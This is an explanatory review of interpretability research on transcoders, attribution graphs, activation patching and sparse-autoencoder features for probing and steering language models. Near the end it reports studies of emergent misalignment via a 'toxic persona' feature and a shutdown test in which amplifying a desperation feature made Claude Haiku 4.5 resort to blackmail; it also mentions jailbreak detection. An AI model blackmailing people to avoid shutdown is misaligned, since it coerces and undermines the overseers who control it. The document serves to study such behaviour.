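SAE features describe what an activation vector contains, but they don't show how one layer's features produce the next layer's, because the MLP between them responds to each feature differently depending on what else is active. A transcoder addresses this by predicting the MLP's output from its input through a sparse set of features, so it can be used in place of the MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

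Anthropic's version is the cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, let each feature read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer $\ell$ adds up the contributions of all features up to that layer:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

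Here $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors they write to layer $\ell$. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features in total and left about 11.5% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and left 21.7% unexplained.

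Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder and called the result the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had kept only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Haiku.

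Errors build up in the replacement model because a mistake at one layer changes the input to the next. To study a single prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They add back the transcoder's error at each layer as a fixed quantity and copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each token draws on. They also freeze the step that rescales the activation vector. These changes guarantee that the local model's output matches the original's exactly, however poor the transcoder is.

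### Attribution graphs

With these parts frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 1.5, it contributes 3. An attribution graph shows all such contributions as links between features, input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs. Error nodes have no incoming links, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one.

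In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku with the 30-million-feature transcoder. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin", alongside a more direct path. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This result is much better evidence of an intermediate step than the feature labels alone.

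Such experiments are a less demanding test than they look. Ameisen and colleagues usually edited groups of features together, often had to set them to negative values instead of zero, and typically reported the layer at which the edit had the largest effect. Their editing method also guarantees some effects of one feature on another. Changes in the model's answer are not guaranteed, so Lindsey and colleagues consider them the most important test.

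### How much of a graph comes from error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues score graphs in two ways. Both use the absolute value of each link and scale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at input tokens rather than error nodes.

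Completeness and the replacement score can differ when features form a chain. For example, if errors supply 20% of the input at every step, completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for two steps and about 0.41 for four.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

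| Transcoder, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement | Influence starting at error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders, so longer paths probably explain much of the difference in replacement scores. These are single examples from a small model, and the graphs had not yet been pruned. People read pruned graphs, which explain less. On a prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, but the default setting kept only 55 nodes and lowered completeness to 0.70.

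The scores also ignore signs, so they are not shares of a causal effect. If a feature pushes an output up by 5 and an error node pushes it down by 4, the feature's share is 5/9, or 56%, although the net push is only 1.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs against the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but differed much more after several layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, although they had lower reconstruction error.

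### How often the graphs are informative

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The quarter is a rough personal judgement about the share of prompts, so it doesn't mean the features explain 25% of Haiku's behaviour.

Many failures come from the frozen attention patterns. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B. The graph traced the answer to features that respond to the letter B. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model selected the option through attention, and attention patterns are held fixed in the graph.

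Error nodes also kept the researchers from tracing what had triggered Haiku's refusal of a malware request whose words had been scrambled to disguise them. Almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node. A transcoder is likely to do badly on unusual text like this, which might be the text an auditor most wants explained.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress, so explaining why it answers a question may require knowing why those features were inactive. Finding the relevant ones among millions of inactive features is hard without a hypothesis. Feature splitting is another problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. They group such features by hand, which makes it harder to tell whether a mechanism found on one prompt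 also works on another.

### A check against a known mechanism

Researchers can test the method on a behaviour that others have already explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to predict a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this to particular MLP neurons that suppress earlier years and promote later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model. The transcoder had an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%, which the paper considers consistent with Anthropic's results.

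The method found features for larger numbers without the laborious experiments of the original study, but their pattern was much messier than that of the neurons in that study. The feature with the most influence on one of the likely answers mainly promoted years above 60, largely regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third, ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

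Some of the odd features may appear because Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt and measured what each would add to the output on its own. Averaging over many prompts might have removed them. Alternatively, the transcoder may compute the answer somewhat differently from GPT-2. We can't tell from this analysis which explanation is right, because it relies on each feature's calculated contribution instead of interventions in GPT-2 itself.

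### A patch that works through an unused route

A successful intervention can also be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's activation from one prompt into its run on another. If they copy only the component along a direction $\mathbf{v}$, the new activation on prompt B is

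$$\mathbf{x}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two activations' components along $\mathbf{v}$.

Suppose the activation has two numbers. The first differs between the prompts, but no later part of the model uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). Patching from A into B along either number's direction alone leaves the answer unchanged. Along the diagonal $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, however, the components of the two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so patching adds (1, 1) to prompt B's activation and gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the model's answer changes.

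The patch activates a normally dormant pathway with a signal that the model does not otherwise use, but a researcher would conclude that the diagonal carries the difference between the prompts. Copying A's entire activation into B reveals the mistake, because it gives (1, 0), which leaves the answer unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They searched for the direction whose patch had the strongest effect, and it was in an MLP layer that earlier researchers had judged unimportant for the task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP layer increased it by 8%. Checking that an edit is no larger than natural differences between prompts wouldn't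 catch this, because a patch along one direction is never larger than the full difference.

The two routes could instead both be real and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of the model would have to contain such a pair. Others have replied that the effects can still be meaningful. *Whose Effect Is It?* argues that, on either view, the patch produces an effect that the network doesn't produce itself.

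SAE features are probably less prone to this problem because SAE training doesn't reward a direction for its effect on the output. But a researcher who tests a million features and keeps the few with the strongest effects is also selecting for effect, and could end up with a direction that mixes an ignored signal with a dormant one.

### A transcoder that computes the answer differently

Transcoders introduce a risk that SAEs don't have. An SAE only redescribes an activation vector, while a transcoder imitates a computation and can reach the same result in a different way (Olah, 2025, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*).

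His example is a layer that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It can do so exactly with two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative ones:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers these units. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects this input and produces the whole answer. This shortcut is sparser because it needs only one active feature for the input, while the true method needs three. The three ordinary features also shifted so that they no longer fired on this input, much as a general feature stops firing on particular inputs under absorption.

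The layer has not memorised anything, so the feature is an artefact of the transcoder's training. Anyone reading the features would wrongly conclude that the layer treats this input as a special case and that each of the three outputs depends on all three inputs. Reconstruction error does not reveal the problem, because the shortcut is accurate on that input. The risk is plausible for language models because web text contains many repeated passages, but Olah presents the note as preliminary and tests only the toy model.

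He also tried a remedy. The Jacobian $J$ of a layer is a table that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Adding the penalty

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} \rVert^2$$

forces the transcoder to respond to small changes as the original does. It removed the memorising feature, though some of the others stayed slightly off. Olah doesn't expect an exact match to be the right goal for a language model, because superposition would blur the model's own Jacobian.

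Cross-layer transcoders can take another kind of shortcut, rewriting a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, shows this in a toy model of a logical formula whose true steps are known.

The sparsity penalty helps to explain why. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty on a feature depends on the combined length of all the vectors it writes. If an early feature already writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, writing another of length 1 to a later layer raises the combined length to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, an increase of 0.41. A separate feature writing that vector at the later layer would add 1. The penalty is therefore lower when the early feature writes the final answer directly than when the transcoder represents the step in between.

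The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had described a possible case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. Shortcuts also shorten paths, which raises the replacement score, so the cross-layer transcoder's higher score doesn't show that it is closer to the model's own method.

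### Why there is no single percentage

The same 10-million-feature transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer model explains about 88% of the variation in the MLP outputs and matches the model's top token on 50% of test prompts. On the "telephone" prompt, its graph scores 0.80 or 0.61, depending on the measure. These numbers differ because they are fractions of different totals and the measures give different weight to explanations that reach an error node.

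The percentage also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. They can set a node to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt, and each choice gives a different baseline. Ameisen and colleagues cite work showing that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to such details.

A perfect dictionary wouldn't solve the problem, because features can interact. Suppose two features drive a behaviour, and compare a model in which either is enough with one that needs both:

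| | First feature off | Second feature off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No change | No change | Behaviour disappears |
| Both are needed | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour disappears |

The effects of removing each feature separately add up to 0% in the first model and 200% in the second, although the two features account for the whole behaviour in both. Real models can be even harder to analyse, because some components become active only when another has been removed. Researchers can divide the credit by a rule, such as averaging each feature's effect over every order of removal, but the result then depends on the rule.

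Researchers still have no standard measure of coverage. The 2026 studies of unfaithful circuits and misleading patches examine whether an explanation is correct, and nobody appears to have published a comparable coverage score for a frontier model that year. Lindsey and colleagues' rough estimate for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from March 2025, remains one of the few figures for a commercial model.

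## Whether the features help with practical tasks

Researchers have no agreed measure of how much of a model its features explain, but they can test whether the features are useful. If a dictionary captures the concepts a model works with, its features should help people detect or control those concepts. Researchers can compare how well the features do this with how well methods that need no dictionary do it.

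### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. They trained classifiers on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful prompts came with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's safeguards. Others came with an instruction that made them harmless, such as a request to count the words. The main test used different collections of prompts, new jailbreaks and new instructions to see whether the classifiers would still work on unfamiliar prompts.

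The team expected SAE features to have an advantage there. A linear probe can use every number in the activation vector, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. A classifier restricted to a few features, such as those for danger or violence, should have less opportunity to do so.

The linear probe clearly outperformed the SAE features, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. (AUROC, or AUC, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A set of about 20 features could, and it also worked on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

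Some of the loss came from the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed most of this loss.

The comparison slightly understates the usefulness of the SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. A feature for question marks separated the harmful and harmless prompts very well, since only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such differences before training, which also kept the linear probe from learning them.

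Other teams had reported similar failures at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of these reports and its own results. It expected SAEs to remain useful for investigating puzzling model behaviour. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

### A comparison on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, because any single task might suit SAEs badly. The tasks include deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a headline appeared on a front page. Most of the results are for Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of 16,000 to a million features.

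One study tested whether SAE probes, which are classifiers trained on SAE features, help someone who can already choose the best of several ordinary classifiers. For each task, the researchers trained five kinds of ordinary classifier, picked the one that did best on validation data, and measured it on separate test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. With plenty of balanced training data, the selection picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no average improvement when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when many training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

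One feature shows how such a failure can happen. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The feature didn't fire on the French phrase, and it fired less on each of 15 translations tested than on the English. Its automated description, "mentions of living rooms", omits this dependence on language.

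The team also found that a weak baseline can easily make SAEs look good. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets when both read only the last token. Taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but it let the SAE probes use the whole text while the baselines still used only the last token. When the team added a baseline that learned how much weight to give each token, the figure fell to 8.7%. Probing performance rose slightly with newer SAE designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

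### What a failed probe implies about the features

A feature's losing to a linear probe is not strong evidence that it is an artefact. A linear probe could use the same weights as the feature's encoder, and would then rank texts in the same order wherever the feature fires. With enough labelled data, a probe should therefore match even a perfect single feature. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the true features might offer only a mild advantage. The failures with scarce or unfamiliar data count more against the features, because good features should have helped most there.

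Smith and colleagues list three possible explanations for the harmful-intent result. The model may have no single variable for harmful intent, in which case the linear probe combines many concepts and a few SAE features can't replace it. The SAE may have missed or distorted the relevant features. Or the SAE may have learned features for accidental patterns as cleanly as for meaningful ones. The question-mark feature, for example, correctly detected question marks, and the problem was in the data. Only missing or distorted features would be defects in the dictionary, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap they caused.

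A good probing score wouldn't settle the matter either, since dictionaries with random decoder directions can also score fairly well.

### Steering a model with features

Steering is a harder test of a feature, because the feature has to change what the model writes. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 500 concepts for each of two layers in both the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, so every concept supposedly had its own feature.

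For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. The table shows averages over both models:

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
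| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best fits labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat the SAE features on both tasks. It takes the average activation vector of texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction.

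The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries and differ only in how the researchers picked the feature. Picking it with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the shortfall came from poor feature labels rather than missing features. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to automated labels that favour individual words over abstract ideas. However, simply counting words scored almost as well as the SAE features picked with labelled examples.

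The linear probe was among the best detectors, but steering with it worked less well than steering with the SAE features. A direction can evidently carry reliable information about a concept without being an effective way to control the model's output, so poor steering doesn't show that a feature's label is wrong.

### Choosing features for their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute poor steering results to the way researchers choose features. Amplifying a feature that fires on "primary", at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model, made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Moderately amplifying a layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. In general, features in the first half of the model reflected its input, while those in the last third affected its output.

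Their output score measures this effect. They list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction should promote most, amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and look at whichever listed token now ranks highest:

$$S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{original}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

Here $r$ is the token's rank among the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary, and $p$ is its probability. If the probability of "hair" rises from almost zero to 0.8, making it the most likely token, the score is about 0.8.

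When Arad and colleagues dropped SAE features with an output score below 0.1, steering Gemma 2 9B on AxBench's concepts scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs, and 0.602 and 0.580 for LoRA. Arad and colleagues describe their result as a two- to threefold improvement for SAEs. But their own runs without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself raised scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose features failed the test, while LoRA's averages cover all 500 concepts. Prompting still scored much higher, at 1.07.

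The output-score filter may not work in other settings. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a method for judging features by both the text that activates them and their effect on the output. The paper tested the method on AxBench concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, averaging the steering score over stricter and looser selections. The new method scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter but only 23.2% higher than using no filter, which implies that the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter. The new method's improvement was also from a very low base of 0.140.

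Better labels can help too. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They matched each feature to the tag it predicted best, kept the 50 best pairs per site, and chose a steering strength for each pair. On two layers of Gemma 2 9B, features for several sites steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though worse than prompting. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so features that detected a topic well usually also steered towards it.

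This seems at odds with AxBench, where better detectors were not better at steering, but differences between the setups could explain the discrepancy. The tags are simpler concepts, on which prompting also scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches from a large pool, while AxBench had to find a feature for every concept on its list. Jørgensen and Hansen's result is good evidence that some features have accurate labels and the expected effect, but it doesn't show how many do.

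Feature splitting adds another difficulty because a concept's effect may be spread over several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering, and that split features pointing in a similar direction to a linear probe can work about as well.

SAE features still perform worse than the original activations on some tasks. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 when applied to the original activations and 42.3 with SAE features. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole difference.

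### Finding concepts that nobody listed

In all of these comparisons, the researcher names a concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs have the advantage when the researcher can't say beforehand which concept will matter. Someone who already knows the concept can collect examples and train a probe, or ask for it in a prompt. They don't rule out SAEs for known concepts, however, and note increasingly positive results there.

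They point to two kinds of success. One is hypothesis generation, in which researchers search a dictionary for features that predict an outcome, such as which news headlines attract readers or which party a speaker in Congress belongs to. Candidate features included headlines that offer instructions and speeches that criticise Congress for inaction. These ideas are familiar, but researchers did not have to propose them in advance. The other is Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which looked for the concepts the model represents while it adds numbers or plans a line of poetry.

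A feature can predict a headline's popularity by tracking a property of the text, even if the language model never uses that feature. Hypothesis generation is therefore evidence that features are useful for studying data. The Haiku work does concern the model, but it yielded satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts.

Dataset cleaning gives the argument some independent support. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature in a million-feature dictionary that fires on ungrammatical sentences. Its output often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from CoLA's labels in 25% of cases. On the sentences that seemed mislabelled, the feature was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on CoLA's labels.

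However, the researchers could have found the problem without an SAE. Most of the sentences that were labelled grammatical but that an ordinary probe marked as ungrammatical were also mislabelled. In a collection of human and AI-written text, a punctuation feature revealed that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. An ordinary probe run over 2.8 million tokens of other text pointed to the same flaw. An SAE still has the advantage that its dictionary can list several patterns separately, often with descriptions, whereas a probe gives one direction that may mix them. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly advise starting with a probe for a known target and considering an SAE when one set of features can serve many questions.

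### Features in studies of commercial models

Developers mostly use features in this exploratory way. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies models that start to behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples. It identifies the feature in a GPT-4o dictionary that most strongly steers the original model towards such behaviour, and calls it the "toxic persona" feature.

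A feature found by searching for strong effects may have a misleading label, so the researchers checked its meaning in three ways. In the text used to train the base model, the feature fired most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they ran the chat model on a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the jailbreaks that activated the feature most were attempts to give the assistant a different character. When they activated the feature artificially, the model's answers fitted the same description. Together, these checks support the label more strongly than any one of them alone, because the SAE was trained only on the base model and the feature kept its meaning after chat training. They test only what the feature means, and separate experiments are needed to establish its role in a misbehaving model.

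Anthropic said in June 2026 that its researchers usually start with transcripts of worrying behaviour and look for features that were active in them. These features often concern general tendencies, such as distress or evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested). The researchers can then use the features to monitor other transcripts or build attribution graphs. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, they compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. An active feature found this way still needs further investigation.

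### Which features change behaviour

In preliminary notes from May 2026, Anthropic showed that it can be hard to tell which features matter. When a model answered a question about the colour of grass, several features of its cross-layer transcoder fired on "green". Two of them had similar activating passages and promoted similar tokens, but suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

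The two features had different effects because they feed different later features. The effective one was linked to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was linked to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. An intervention that fails on one prompt therefore doesn't show that a feature is an artefact, because the feature may affect the output on other prompts.

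To see whether these links help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Activating passages | 0.457 |
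| Passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Passages and linked later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The passages researchers normally use to write labels were barely better than chance here. These groups were deliberately difficult, and ten is a small number, but auditors face the same problem when many features share a label.

In a study of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic used a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible for the shutdown is having an affair. Haiku normally recognises the test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Several features seemed to be about desperation, but only one was linked to features for acting on it, while the others were linked to discussing it. Amplifying that one feature made Haiku resort to blackmail, but amplifying the others did not. This shows only that the feature can produce the behaviour.

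The number of active features is another obstacle. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token answer produces 50,000 feature activations for an auditor to sort through, many of them about grammar or particular words. Anthropic's June 2026 notes describe a turn-averaged SAE, which averages the activation vectors over a whole conversation turn and then finds features in the average. With this method, the same answer would have about 100 active features in total.

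The researchers trained a turn-averaged SAE and an ordinary one on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. In one conversation, the model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time with those features, compared with 95% with ordinary ones, which often capture specific words. Averaging also discards the position of each activation, so an auditor who wants to trace a behaviour to particular words needs the ordinary SAE.
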